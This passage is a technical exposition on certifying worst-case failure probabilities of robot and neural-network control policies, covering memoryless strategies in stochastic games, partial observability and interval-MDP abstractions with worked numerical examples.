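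Zielonka, in *Perfect-information Stochastic Parity Games*, proves the same for parity games, where the largest number that recurs forever decides who wins. His proof helps explain why memory doesn't help. If a player has two moves in some state, removing either one gives a smaller game. Zielonka shows that the original game has the same values as whichever smaller game is better for that player. Repeating this until each state has one move left produces a memoryless strategy. For the robot, keeping only *press* in *close* gives a worst case of 0.100 from *clear*, and keeping only *shadow* gives about 0.130. An environment that switches between the two moves cannot exceed the higher value.

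### How the proof works

McIver and Morgan begin with a strategy for each player that fixes the player's choice after every history. Only chance remains, so the game becomes a tree of random events with an expected payoff. The same strategies can be used in the arithmetic, where each ⊔ or ⊓ then takes the side the strategy picks instead of the larger or smaller one, and the result equals the expected payoff. Only loops need care, because their trees are infinite. McIver and Morgan stop play after n passes round the loop and set the payoff there to 0 for μ or 1 for ν. The expected payoff of this shortened game equals the result of applying the loop's body n times, starting from 0 or 1, and both converge to the right value as n grows.

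They then replace choices with tests on the current state. For any formula φ on a finite model, they find tests that can replace every ⊔ without changing the value, and other tests that do the same for every ⊓. In the robot example, a test replaces "*press* or *shadow*" with a fixed move in *close*. Since the tests depend only on the current state, each set of tests is a memoryless strategy.

The equality of minimax and maximin now follows quickly. Let V be the value of φ. If Min follows the tests for ⊓, the remaining formula contains only maxima and still has value V. No strategy of Max, with or without memory, can beat those maxima, so Max gets at most V. In the same way, Max gets at least V by following the tests for ⊔. Hence

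inf over σ of sup over τ ≤ V ≤ sup over τ of inf over σ.

The opposite inequality between the outer terms always holds, because a player never does worse by knowing the other's strategy. All three quantities are therefore equal.

### Why a locally best move can fail

The hard part is finding the tests. One approach is to solve the equations and then pick, in each state, a move whose average equals the solution V there. This works for Min under μ, because if Min's picks reproduce V, then V also solves the equations with those picks fixed, so their least solution cannot be larger than V.

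For Max, the same idea can fail. Suppose a person in *close* may also stand still, which leaves the robot in *close* for another step. The equation becomes

x(close) = max(0.2, 0.15 + 0.85 · x(clear), x(close)),

and its least solution is still 6/23, about 0.261. Standing still now looks exactly as good as *shadow*, since both give 6/23. But a person who always stands still never causes a collision, so this choice yields 0. In Reach the environment plays Max under μ, so an attack that uses locally best moves may do no harm at all.

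Sometimes a simple rule for ties is enough. McIver and Morgan's investor should reserve as soon as the expected price next month is at least the value of the whole game, and so never waits when reserving already yields the full value. For example, when the price is 6 dollars, with even odds of rising and the cap at 10, the expected price and the game's value are both 6.00, so the investor reserves at once.

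For the general case, McIver and Morgan adapt a technique of Everett's. They use numbers x slightly below the solution, chosen so that one application of the loop's body strictly raises every positive number. For the robot, x(clear) = 0.12 and x(close) = 0.25 work. *Crowd* raises the first number to 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and *shadow* raises the second to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.12 = 0.252. Standing still leaves the second number at 0.25, so it no longer ties with *shadow*.

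We still have to show that the moves chosen this way achieve x. Fixing these moves and any choices of Min gives a loop body g with least fixed point m. Since no choices remain, g is a constant plus a weighted sum.

We start with the states where m = 0. Play from these states can never reach a state where m is positive or collect a payoff. So g(x) at each of them is an average of values of x within this group, with weights that add up to at most 1. The largest x in the group cannot be strictly below such an average, so x must be 0 throughout the group.

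Now take a small δ > 0 and let y = m + δ(m − x). Because x is 0 wherever m is 0, y is non-negative for small enough δ. Since g is a constant plus a weighted sum,

g(y) = m + δ(m − g(x)) ≤ m + δ(m − x) = y.

The least fixed point m is at most any non-negative y with g(y) ≤ y. Taking y = m + δ(m − x) gives m ≤ m + δ(m − x), so x ≤ m. The chosen moves therefore achieve at least x.

For every ε > 0, this gives a memoryless strategy within ε of the value. A finite model has only finitely many deterministic memoryless strategies, so one of them must recur for arbitrarily small ε, and that strategy achieves the value exactly. The argument also uses finiteness earlier, to choose a single δ that works for all states.

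### The running example, solved

Write c for the unsafe probability from *clear*. Each of the environment's four memoryless strategies gives one equation.

| Move in *clear* | Move in *close* | Equation | Unsafe probability from *clear* |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | press | c = 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.020 |
| crowd | press | c = 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.100 |
| calm | shadow | c = 0.1 × (0.15 + 0.85c) | 0.016 |
| crowd | shadow | c = 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.85c) | 3/23, about 0.130 |

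The worst case is 3/23, so the robot meets its limit of 0.15 in this model.

An attacker who looks only one step ahead would choose *press*, which causes a collision with probability 0.2 rather than 0.15. The attacker's best result with *press* is 0.100, so this greedy attack understates the worst case by almost a quarter. If the limit had been 0.12, testers who relied on this attack would have approved a robot that fails the requirement.

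Ranking the moves in *close* also requires knowing what happens in *clear*. *Press* is more harmful if the move in *clear* is *calm*, because a robot that returns to *clear* will then probably reach the goal. *Shadow* is more harmful only if a crowd is likely to bring the robot close to people again.

Listing strategies works only for tiny models. A model with 20 states and three moves in each already has 3²⁰ strategies, about 3.5 billion, so larger models need the algorithms used in a later step of the procedure.

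### An upper bound that needs no theorem about memory

The proof that 3/23 is an upper bound doesn't need memoryless strategies. Each state has its solved number: 3/23 for *clear*, 6/23 for *close*, 1 for *unsafe* and 0 for *goal*. Whatever move the environment picks, the average number after the step is at most the number before it. *Press*, for example, lowers the number from 6/23 to an average of 0.2. Memory can change which move the environment picks, but no move raises the average. So for runs that start in *clear*, the average is at most 3/23 after any number of steps. Runs that have ended in a collision each count as 1 in this average, so the probability of a collision is at most 3/23.

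Kiefer and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this argument for games with countably many states. The theorem on memoryless strategies also shows that some memoryless attack reaches the bound, so the bound is exact for the model. Testers can try that attack on the real system. The theorem also justifies any method that searches only memoryless strategies.

The effect of a failed condition therefore depends on how p was computed. Usually only the witness attack is lost if p came from solving the equations. But a search through memoryless strategies may give a p that is too low, so the certificate is void.

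### Time limits

Suppose the requirement concerns only collisions within k steps. In *close*, *press* is still worth 0.2. With one or two steps left, *shadow* is worth only 0.15, because a robot that returns to *clear* needs two more steps before it can collide. With three steps left, *shadow* is worth 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.235, so it becomes the better move and remains better with more steps left.

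The best attack therefore depends on the time left. Over four steps from *clear*, the environment should play *crowd*, then *shadow*, then *crowd* again if the robot returns, and finally *press*. This gives 0.5 × 0.235 = 0.1175. An environment that always shadows achieves only about 0.107, as does a memoryless attack that randomises between *press* and *shadow*. Searching only memoryless strategies would therefore lead to certifying a four-step limit of 0.11 that the robot does not meet.

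Adding a clock to the state fixes this, but multiplies the number of states by roughly k. A memoryless strategy in the larger model is a strategy with a step counter in the original one. Another option is to keep the original model and use the bound without a time limit. That bound is sound because every collision within k steps is also a collision at some time, but it is looser, at 0.130 instead of 0.1175.

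### Requirements with several stages

McIver and Morgan's theorem allows a different test for each place in the formula where a choice occurs, so a strategy that is memoryless in their sense can still make different moves in the same physical state, depending on which part of the formula play has reached.

Suppose a delivery robot keeps returning to a junction, where the staff send it either to a laboratory or to a kitchen. Harm occurs if it visits the laboratory and later enters the kitchen, because it may carry contamination. The formula is

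μX. ((μY. (1 if in the kitchen, else max_b {b}Y)) if in the laboratory, else max_b {b}X).

Because max_b appears twice, the environment may use one rule before the laboratory visit and another after it. If the staff send the robot first to the laboratory and then to the kitchen, harm occurs with probability 1. But if they must always make the same choice at the junction, the robot either never reaches the kitchen or never visits the laboratory, so a search through such fixed choices returns a harm probability of 0.

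The equations give the correct value of 1, and a witness attack exists. To carry it out in the real building, the environment must remember whether the robot has been in the laboratory, which takes one bit. Adding this bit to the state makes the attack memoryless in the ordinary sense too. The time limit is a special case. A four-step requirement, written out in full, contains four copies of max_b, and the clock records which copy play has reached.

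In Reach, max_b appears only once. Play passes through its whole chain of ⊔ operators without leaving the state, so the tests combine into one move per state.

### Infinitely many states or moves

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a robot whose position is a real number, because the robot has infinitely many states and an optimal strategy may not exist. Suppose the environment is climbing an infinite ladder. On rung n, it can attack, which succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n, or climb to rung n + 1. The value is 1 on every rung, because the environment can climb as high as it likes before attacking. But no strategy achieves this value, since every attack succeeds with probability below 1 and climbing forever never causes harm. The last step of McIver and Morgan's proof fails here because there are infinitely many strategies, and no single one comes within every ε of the value.

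The value p = 1 is still correct here, but there is no exact witness attack. More generally, Mio proved that the game and the formula have equal values on infinite models too, but notes that optimal strategies may not exist there and that even near-optimal ones may need unbounded memory.

If the policy is fixed and the property is simple reachability, a near-optimal attack still needs no memory. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022) credits Donald Ornstein with a proof that, in an MDP with countably many states, Max has a deterministic memoryless strategy within any ε of the value. On the ladder, one such strategy climbs until n is at least 1/ε and then attacks. According to *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017), reachability is the only objective in its classification for which such strategies suffice in all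 countable MDPs. Zielonka mentions infinite one-player games where the player must keep returning to certain states, as in Patrol, and needs memory even to come close to the value.

Games are worse when Min has infinitely many moves, as it does if an agent can choose its speed or steering angle freely. In an example from the 2022 paper, Min picks any whole number i, and play reaches the target after exactly i more steps. If the target is a collision, the agent cannot avoid it, so the risk is 1. But the agent can postpone the collision beyond any time limit k, so the risk within k steps is always 0. The usual way to approximate the least fixed point is to compute these risks for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and take the limit. Here the limit is 0 but the least fixed point is 1, so the resulting bound is invalid.

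The main theorem of that paper gives an even more extreme case. Kiefer et al. construct a turn-based game where Max can reach the target with probability 1 from every state. But if Max may use only a step counter and a finite private memory, Min can push the probability below any ε > 0. An analyst who searched only memoryless attacks would find almost no risk, even though the true risk is 1.

Memoryless strategies can be insufficient for the agent too. Kiefer and colleagues' 2024 paper includes a model with one working state, in which the player in Min's role tries to avoid failure and can always choose a safer action. Action j leads to failure with probability 2^(−(j+1)). A player who uses action i + k in round i, counting rounds from 0, fails with total probability at most 2^(−k), so the unsafe value is 0. A memoryless player takes the same risk in every round and eventually fails with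 probability 1. If the deployed agent is a network whose output depends only on the current state, the value of this game is not a valid bound for it, and the bound has to be computed from the agent's fixed policy.

The procedure avoids these problems by applying the theorem to a finite abstraction rather than to the robot. This requires a separate proof that the abstraction is sound.

### Moves made at the same time

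If the agent's policy is fixed, the theorem still holds when the agent and environment move simultaneously, because only the environment has choices left. In a finite model, some deterministic memoryless attack is optimal. Simultaneous moves cause difficulties if the agent still has choices.

The value still exists in that case, so a bound from solving the concurrent game is valid. The environment may have no optimal attack, as in the snowball game, where the runner plays Max. However, Max has a single memoryless strategy that is optimal from every state where an optimal strategy exists. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux proved this result, and Kiefer and colleagues (2024) give a new proof.

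A search must now include random strategies. In the left-or-right game, harm occurs if the agent and the environment pick the same side. If the environment always picks left, the agent can avoid harm by picking right. A search through deterministic attacks therefore gives a risk of 0, although the true value is 1/2.

The probabilities in these random strategies can be extremely small. Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015), in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, measure this by a strategy's patience, which is 1 divided by the smallest non-zero probability it uses. They describe a game called Purgatory, in which a prisoner repeatedly tries to escape. In each round of an attempt, a guard secretly picks a number from 1 to m, and the prisoner guesses it. The prisoner escapes after N correct guesses in a row. The guard wins if a guess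 is too high, but a guess that is too low just starts a new attempt. The guard also wins if the attempts go on forever.

The prisoner can escape with probability as close to 1 as desired, but only by taking some risks extremely rarely. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, studied the version with two choices per position and n positions. They proved that any memoryless strategy within ε < 1/2 of the value must use non-zero probabilities below

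(ε² / (1 − ε))^(2^(n−2)).

For ε = 0.1 and n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a positive number that small, so a computer would round it to 0 and change the strategy completely.

The safety player has the advantage of always having an optimal memoryless strategy in a finite game. Chatterjee and colleagues note that a locally optimal random choice in each state is enough. In Purgatory, careful play doesn't help the guard, because the prisoner's value is 1 anyway. But in the Purgatory Duel, which the same paper introduces, a fair coin decides before each attempt who guesses and who guards, and the safety player also needs doubly exponential patience. Asadi and Chatterjee note that doubly exponential patience is necessary and sufficient for near-optimal memoryless strategies of either player.

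So a designer may be unable to store the strategy that achieves the certified value. Rounding its probabilities produces a different policy, which the original bound does not cover. But the designer can fix the rounded strategy, which leaves an MDP for the environment, and compute a new bound for the policy that will run.

### Hidden information

All the results so far assume that both players see the current state, but a pedestrian doesn't know the robot's battery level or planned route. A player who sees only part of the state can gain from remembering past observations and moves, so memoryless strategies are no longer enough. In general, no algorithm can compute the exact answer in this setting.

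The proof uses probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word letter by letter, and each letter a has a matrix M_a of transition probabilities. If d is the row of starting probabilities and α is a column with 1 for accepting states and 0 for others, the automaton accepts the word a₁a₂…aₙ with probability

d M_a₁ M_a₂ ⋯ M_aₙ α.

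The emptiness problem for probabilistic automata is to decide whether some word has an acceptance probability above a given number ξ. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) observes that a probabilistic automaton is almost the same as an MDP, with letters as actions. The difference is that whoever chooses the word cannot see the state. The problem becomes one about safety if we add a move "stop" that leads from accepting states to *unsafe* and from all other states to *goal*. An environment that cannot see the state can then make the probability of reaching *unsafe* exceed ξ if and only if some word is accepted with probability above ξ.

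Fijalkow (2014) recalls in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* that emptiness is undecidable for probabilistic automata, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every automaton. It is also undecidable whether acceptance probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (2011) proves this even for automata with a single probabilistic transition. Restricting the player to finite memory doesn't make the problems decidable, because the undecidability results for finite words carry over to that case, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013).

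However, a certificate needs only an upper bound, not the exact answer. Letting the environment see the whole state can only raise the bound, just like letting it see the agent's random pick, and it turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. But the witness attack may then depend on facts that a real pedestrian cannot observe, and so be impossible to carry out in practice.

Letting the agent see the full state has the opposite effect. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors, and a dangerous spill is equally likely to be in either one. If the robot cannot detect the spill, every policy enters it with probability 1/2. If a solver treats the robot as Min and lets it see the state, the robot always takes the clear corridor and the solver returns a risk of 0, which is not a valid bound for the robot that cannot detect the spill.

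The remedy is to fix the policy before solving the game, as a function of what its sensors detect. If the policy has a memory, the state must include it, and random sensor noise becomes part of the transition probabilities. The solver then cannot change the corridor robot's risk of 1/2, and only the environment can act on the full state.

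## Building a finite abstraction of a neural network policy

The third step of the procedure groups the agent's infinitely many states into finitely many regions, so that the theorem on memoryless strategies applies. The finite model must also be sound, meaning its worst-case risk is never below the real one.

Edoardo Bacci and David Parker published two versions of a method for building a finite abstraction of a neural network policy. The 2020 version, MOSAIC, handles policies that pick one fixed action in each state. The 2022 version also handles policies that pick actions at random. Both require a known model of the environment and bound the probability of failure within k steps.

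### The model to abstract

A state s is a list of n real numbers. The policy picks action a with probability π(s)(a), and the environment then moves to the state E(s, a). In the 2022 version E is deterministic, so the policy's random picks are the only source of chance. Let F_k(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within k steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and F_0(s) = 0 if s is safe. For a safe state and k ≥ 1,

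F_k(s) = Σ_a π(s)(a) · F_{k−1}(E(s, a)).

An agent with finitely many actions can reach only finitely many states in k steps from a single start state, so a computer can evaluate this formula directly. But a certificate has to cover a set of start states, such as every distance between 4 and 5 metres, and each state has its own tree of possible runs. Bacci and Parker introduced regions to treat all these trees at once.

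### Boxes, octagons and template polyhedra

The simplest region is a box, which gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. Boxes are easy to compute with, but they lose any connection between variables. Suppose a cart has position x and speed v, both between 0 and 1, and each step adds v to x. After one step, the possible states form a parallelogram of area 1. The smallest box around it has x between 0 and 2 and v between 0 and 1, so its area is 2. This box includes the state x = 1.8 and v = 0.2, although the cart can only reach 1.8 if its speed is at least 0.8. If the unsafe states are those with x above 1.5 and v below 0.4, the cart cannot reach them in this step, but the box includes some of them.

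An octagon also bounds the sum and difference of each pair of variables. Here, the bound 0 ≤ x − v ≤ 1 describes the parallelogram exactly. After a second step, the exact bound is on x − 2v, which an octagon cannot represent. The true area is still 1, while the octagon has area 2 and the box has area 3.

Boxes and octagons are both template polyhedra. A template is a fixed list of directions δ_1, …, δ_m, and a region is the set of states s with δ_i · s ≤ d_i for every i, so regions differ only in the numbers d_i. In n dimensions, boxes need 2n directions and octagons need 2n². More directions give a closer fit, but each one adds an optimisation problem every time the method computes a region.

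### Where a region can lead

For a region R and an action a, the abstraction needs a region Ê(R, a) that contains E(s, a) for every s in R. MOSAIC computes it by interval arithmetic. With a template, the new d_i for each direction δ_i is the maximum of δ_i · E(s, a) over all s in R. If E is linear, finding each maximum is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If E is curved, one can replace it with linear functions that bound it from above and below. The resulting region may be larger than necessary, which loosens the bound but keeps it sound.

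Bacci, Mirco Giacobbe and Parker had already used template polyhedra in a 2021 method, before the 2022 paper. That method checked whether any run leaves the safe region, without considering probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) credits it as the first to verify that a neural network policy keeps a system in a safe region for unlimited time.

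### Bounding the network's outputs

The next step is to find out what the policy may do in a region. A typical policy network consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get x, then outputs y = max(0, x), a function called ReLU. The last layer outputs one number per action, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the action more likely.

To find the largest value of a logit over a region, one can write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's weighted sum lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The constraints

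y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·t, y ≤ x − l·(1 − t), with t equal to 0 or 1,

describe the unit exactly. If t = 1, they force y = x, and if t = 0, they force y = 0. Units whose sum has the same sign throughout the region need no t. Maximising and minimising each logit under these constraints gives its exact range over the region.

MOSAIC used a cheaper version. Allowing t to take any value between 0 and 1 leaves an ordinary linear program, in which each undecided unit satisfies

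y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 1, a unit with x = 0 may then output anything up to 0.5, although the real output is 0. The ranges become wider but remain valid.

A network with two layers of 64 units can have as many as 128 undecided units, which gives 2¹²⁸ combinations of t. Solvers usually need to examine only a tiny fraction of them, but the problem is NP-hard. Marzari and colleagues compared tools that check single decisions of reinforcement-learning policies and found that methods which pass bounds through the network layer by layer consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. These methods can replace the mixed-integer program because an abstraction may need thousands of checks and can use any valid range.

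### From logits to action probabilities

If the policy always takes the action with the highest logit, the abstraction has to divide each region into pieces where that action is the same. For each action, MOSAIC adds a layer whose output is negative where the network picks the action and positive elsewhere, and then bounds that output over the region. If the bounds have different signs, it cuts the region in half across its longest side and repeats the check on each half. Some pieces along the boundary between two actions may remain undecided at the finest allowed size, and a sound abstraction has to include every action the network might take in them.

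Finding every part of a region where a network picks a given action can take a very long time. Marzari and colleagues cite a test on an aircraft collision-avoidance network in which an exact method took 6,352 seconds. The approximate method PREMAP took 12.8 seconds to find 90.8% of the states that lead to an unsafe action, and it included no wrong ones. Two sampling methods took less than a second, but 0.02% and 0.06% of what they returned was wrong. An abstraction can treat the states PREMAP misses as undecided, but the sampling methods' errors would invalidate the proof unless the certificate accounted for them separately.

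Policies that act at random usually turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If z_a is the logit of action a, then

π(s)(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{b≠a} exp(z_b − z_a)).

In the last form, raising z_a shrinks every term of the sum, so the probability of a rises. Raising any other logit lowers it. The probability is therefore largest when a's own logit is at its upper limit and the others are at their lower limits. If each logit z_b lies between l_b and u_b over the region, the bounds are

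upper(a) = exp(u_a) / (exp(u_a) + Σ_{b≠a} exp(l_b)),

lower(a) = exp(l_a) / (exp(l_a) + Σ_{b≠a} exp(u_b)).

(The rule printed in Bacci and Parker's 2022 paper has 1 minus a lower bound where the lower bound itself belongs.)

Suppose a robot can brake or drive on, and over some region the logit for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the logit for driving on between −1 and 0. The probability of braking is then between 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.731 and 1/(1 + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.953. In the earlier example, a person who steps out is hit with probability 0.02 if the robot brakes and 0.5 if it drives on. The worst-case probability of a hit over this region is 0.731 × 0.02 + 0.269 × 0.5 ≈ 0.149, more than twice the 0.068 when the robot brakes with probability 0.9.

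Much of this excess can come from bounding the logits separately, because they often rise and fall together. Only their differences affect the softmax, and linear programming can bound the difference of two logits as easily as a single logit. If the difference here stays between 1.8 and 2.4, the probability of braking is between 0.858 and 0.917, and the worst case drops to about 0.088.

### Splitting regions

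If a region is large, the policy may behave very differently across it, and the probability intervals become too wide to be useful. Bacci and Parker's 2022 method therefore sets a maximum interval width and splits any region whose intervals exceed it. To choose a cut, it samples the policy at points in the region and looks for a boundary, along one of the template's directions, that best separates high-probability points from low-probability ones.

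With two actions, one can estimate the number of pieces needed from the slope of the softmax, which is at most 1/4. If the difference between the logits varies by w over a region, the probability varies by at most w/4. Suppose the difference rises evenly from −2 to 2 as a pedestrian's distance changes, and the probability therefore rises from 0.12 to 0.88. Cutting the range of distances into ten equal pieces gives probability intervals at most 0.1 wide. If the probability also depends on other variables, the method may have to cut along those too, and the number of pieces can grow rapidly with the number of variables.

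### Assembling the interval MDP

The finite model is an interval MDP. For each choice in a state, it gives every possible next state a lower and an upper probability. Any distribution within these limits that adds up to 1 is allowed. In this model:

- Each state is a region R. It counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe real state.
- Each choice in R is one of its pieces R_j. The pieces are choices and not random outcomes, because nothing is known about where in R the real state lies.
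- After the choice of R_j, action a leads to the region Ê(R_j, a), with a probability between lower(a) and upper(a) for that piece.

The method starts with the regions that cover the start states and adds their successors until it has covered k steps. Many new regions lie inside older ones, and an optional containment check reuses the older region in these cases instead of adding a new state. This is sound because a bound for all states in a region also holds for any part of it, but the bound can be looser because the older region may contain riskier states. If the method adds regions in order of depth, it also explores the older region at least as many steps ahead as it would the new one.

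The theorem on memoryless strategies allows only finitely many moves, but in an interval MDP, whoever picks the probabilities has infinitely many options. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) make the options finite by considering only corners, which are allowed distributions that are not mixtures of other allowed ones. The average risk is linear in the probabilities, so some corner always achieves the maximum, and each interval MDP has finitely many corners. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states. Eleven next states that each have the interval from 1/22 to 3/22 give 2,772 corners, but solvers can find the worst one without listing them all.

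For requirements that have no end, such as Patrol, a lower limit of 0 also matters, because the transition may never happen. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every possible transition has a lower limit above 0, and they show that verifying a stable one reduces to ordinary MDP analysis. The softmax bounds always give stable intervals, because lower(a) is positive whenever the logits are finite.

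### Why the bound is sound

Let F̂_k(R) be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe region from R within k steps in the interval MDP. It is 1 if R is unsafe, and F̂_0(R) = 0 otherwise. For the other regions and k ≥ 1,

F̂_k(R) = max_j max_p Σ_a p(a) · F̂_{k−1}(Ê(R_j, a)),

where p ranges over the distributions that the intervals of R_j allow. Bacci and Parker's theorem is that F_k(s) ≤ F̂_k(R) for every real state s in R.

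The proof is by induction on k. If R is unsafe, F̂_k(R) = 1 and there is nothing to prove. If R is not unsafe, then s is safe, so for k = 0 both sides are 0. Now suppose the theorem holds for k − 1 steps. The state s lies in some piece R_j. The policy's true probabilities π(s)(a) lie within the intervals of that piece and add up to 1, so p(a) = π(s)(a) is an allowed distribution. The real next state E(s, a) lies in Ê(R_j, a), so by assumption its risk is at most F̂_{k−1}(Ê(R_j, a)). Therefore

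F_k(s) = Σ_a π(s)(a) · F_{k−1}(E(s, a)) ≤ Σ_a π(s)(a) · F̂_{k−1}(Ê(R_j, a)) ≤ F̂_k(R).

The proof in the 2022 paper defines p by setting every action's probability to its upper limit. These limits can add up to more than 1, in which case p is not a distribution. The proof works if p uses the policy's true probabilities instead, so the theorem still holds.

The theorem extends to unlimited time if the construction closes, meaning that every successor of every region is also in the finite model. As k grows, F_k(s) approaches the probability of ever failing from s, and every F̂_k(R) is at most the model's value for Reach. That value is therefore an upper bound on the probability of ever failing from any s in R. If the construction stops at depth k, it supports a claim about only k steps.

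### Adding an environment that chooses

Bacci and Parker's environment never chooses. To certify a worst case over surroundings, we add a finite set of environment moves b, so that the next state is E(s, a, b). The real risk becomes

F_k(s) = max_b Σ_a π(s)(a) · F_{k−1}(E(s, a, b)),

and the abstract one becomes

F̂_k(R) = max_b max_j max_p Σ_a p(a) · F̂_{k−1}(Ê(R_j, a, b)).

The proof barely changes. We take the move b that is worst for s and repeat the argument for b, which is also available in the abstract model. If the car ahead may brake, hold its speed or accelerate, a region with four pieces has twelve choices instead of four. The maximising side makes all of these choices, so the model remains a single-player interval MDP.

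Some moves come from a continuous range, such as how hard the car ahead brakes. One can divide the range into finitely many intervals and, for each interval, compute successor regions that cover the results of every move in it.

In these formulas, the environment chooses b before the policy samples its action. If the environment can react to that action within the same step, the maximum over b has to go inside the sum, after p(a). If the agent also has choices, as it does under a shield, a minimum over its permitted actions goes in front of the maxima, which makes the model a stochastic game. The resulting bound holds for an agent that chooses its action based on the region, because the minimum comes before the choice of the piece.

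Randomness in the environment is easier to model if its probabilities are known. MOSAIC included faults that made each action run twice with probability 0.2. The piece R_j then leads to one region with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2. Since MOSAIC's policies were deterministic, these probabilities were exact and the model was an ordinary MDP.

### What the experiments found

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The policies had three layers of 64 units, and both abstractions covered seven steps. The pendulum abstraction grew to about 160,000 states, and to 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. In each round, the method split start regions with high bounds on the probability of failure and rebuilt the model from there. The cart abstraction had up to 75,000 states. The pendulum run took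 about 50 minutes and the cart run about 30. For part of the pendulum's start region the bound was 0, which proves that the policy cannot fail from there within seven steps, even with the faults.

The 2022 experiments used policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and each run had a three-hour limit.

| Task | Steps | Setting | Bound on failure | States | Minutes |
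|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | boxes, containment check on | 0.63 | 7,796 | – |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | octagons, containment check on | 0.0 | 6,273 | – |
| Cruise control | 7 | smallest model | 0.62 | 3,776 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | most precise bound | 0.031 | 16,899 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | – | 0.057 | – | – |

For the same bouncing ball task, the octagons prove that the real risk is 0. The entire 0.63 therefore comes from using boxes, even though the model with boxes had more states. In cruise control, a model about 4.5 times larger reduced the bound by a factor of 20. A designer who saw only the 0.62 might have rejected an acceptable policy. Determining how much of an upper bound comes from the abstraction requires a lower bound too.

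Most of the time went into building the abstraction rather than solving it, so faster model checkers would have helped little. Later work has mainly tried to build abstractions with less computation or more precision. Comparing the results is difficult because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, there are no standard benchmarks for verifying policies over many steps.

### Training the policy on regions

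The bounds on logits and probabilities are necessary because a policy can behave differently at every point of a region. Zhang's *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes avoiding this by dividing the state space into finitely many regions and then training the policy on them. The network takes the region containing the current state as input, so its output is the same throughout the region.

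In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this to policies that choose actions probabilistically. They call the regions decision units. One run of the network gives the exact action probabilities for a whole unit, whatever the network's architecture, so the abstraction needs neither mixed-integer programming nor softmax bounds. Successor regions can still overlap several units, and the model represents this uncertainty as nondeterministic choices.

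The fixed units also let Yang and colleagues reuse abstract states, so the number of states grows more slowly from step to step. They obtained tighter bounds than the best earlier method, over longer horizons and with less computation. However, a designer has to choose the units before training. The method does not certify an existing network that takes exact sensor values as input unless the designer rounds those values to the units, which changes the policy.

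### Environments that are already finite

Some environments, such as grid worlds and many games, have finitely many states, so Gross and Spieker need no regions for them. Their method builds a Markov chain over the states the policy can reach. It includes every action the policy chooses with positive probability and weights each action's transitions by that probability. The model checker Storm then solves the chain. The network can have any size because the method only queries it.

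A simpler model follows only the policy's most likely action in each state. In a version of the game Crazy Climber, where a climber has to avoid falling objects, the network had two layers of 1,024 units. The simpler model had 8,192 states and gave a collision probability of 0, while the full model had 40,960 states, took 1,313 seconds, and gave a collision probability of 1. Both results are correct, because an agent that always takes its most likely action never collides, while one that samples its actions from the policy, as in training, is certain to collide eventually. In a grid world with two moving obstacles, both models gave a probability of 0.84 for a collision within 100 steps, but the full model had 15,625 states and the simpler one had 625.

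### Tighter models than interval MDPs

Bacci and Parker's models allow only finitely many outcomes per step, which excludes continuous noise such as gusts of wind. Other abstractions handle such noise by dividing its range into parts with known probabilities. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) shows that representing the result as an interval MDP discards useful information.

In their example, the noise has five parts, each with probability 1/5, and there are six regions in a row. The first part leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to region 5 or 6. An interval MDP records only that regions 1 and 6 each have a probability of at most 1/5 and the others at most 2/5. It therefore allows the distribution (1/5, 2/5, 2/5, 0, 0, 0), although the real system enters region 5 or 6 with probability at least 1/5.

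Their alternative is a set-valued MDP. Each part c of the noise leads with its exact probability P(c) to a set of regions q_c, and the opponent then picks a region within that set. The worst-case risk after the step is

Σ_c P(c) · max over R in q_c of x(R),

where x(R) is the risk from region R. Suppose the six regions have risks 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. The interval MDP gives 0.5/5 + 2 × 0.4/5 + 2 × 0.3/5 = 0.38. The set-valued MDP gives (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.24. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same regions and noise parts, the set-valued bound is never looser.

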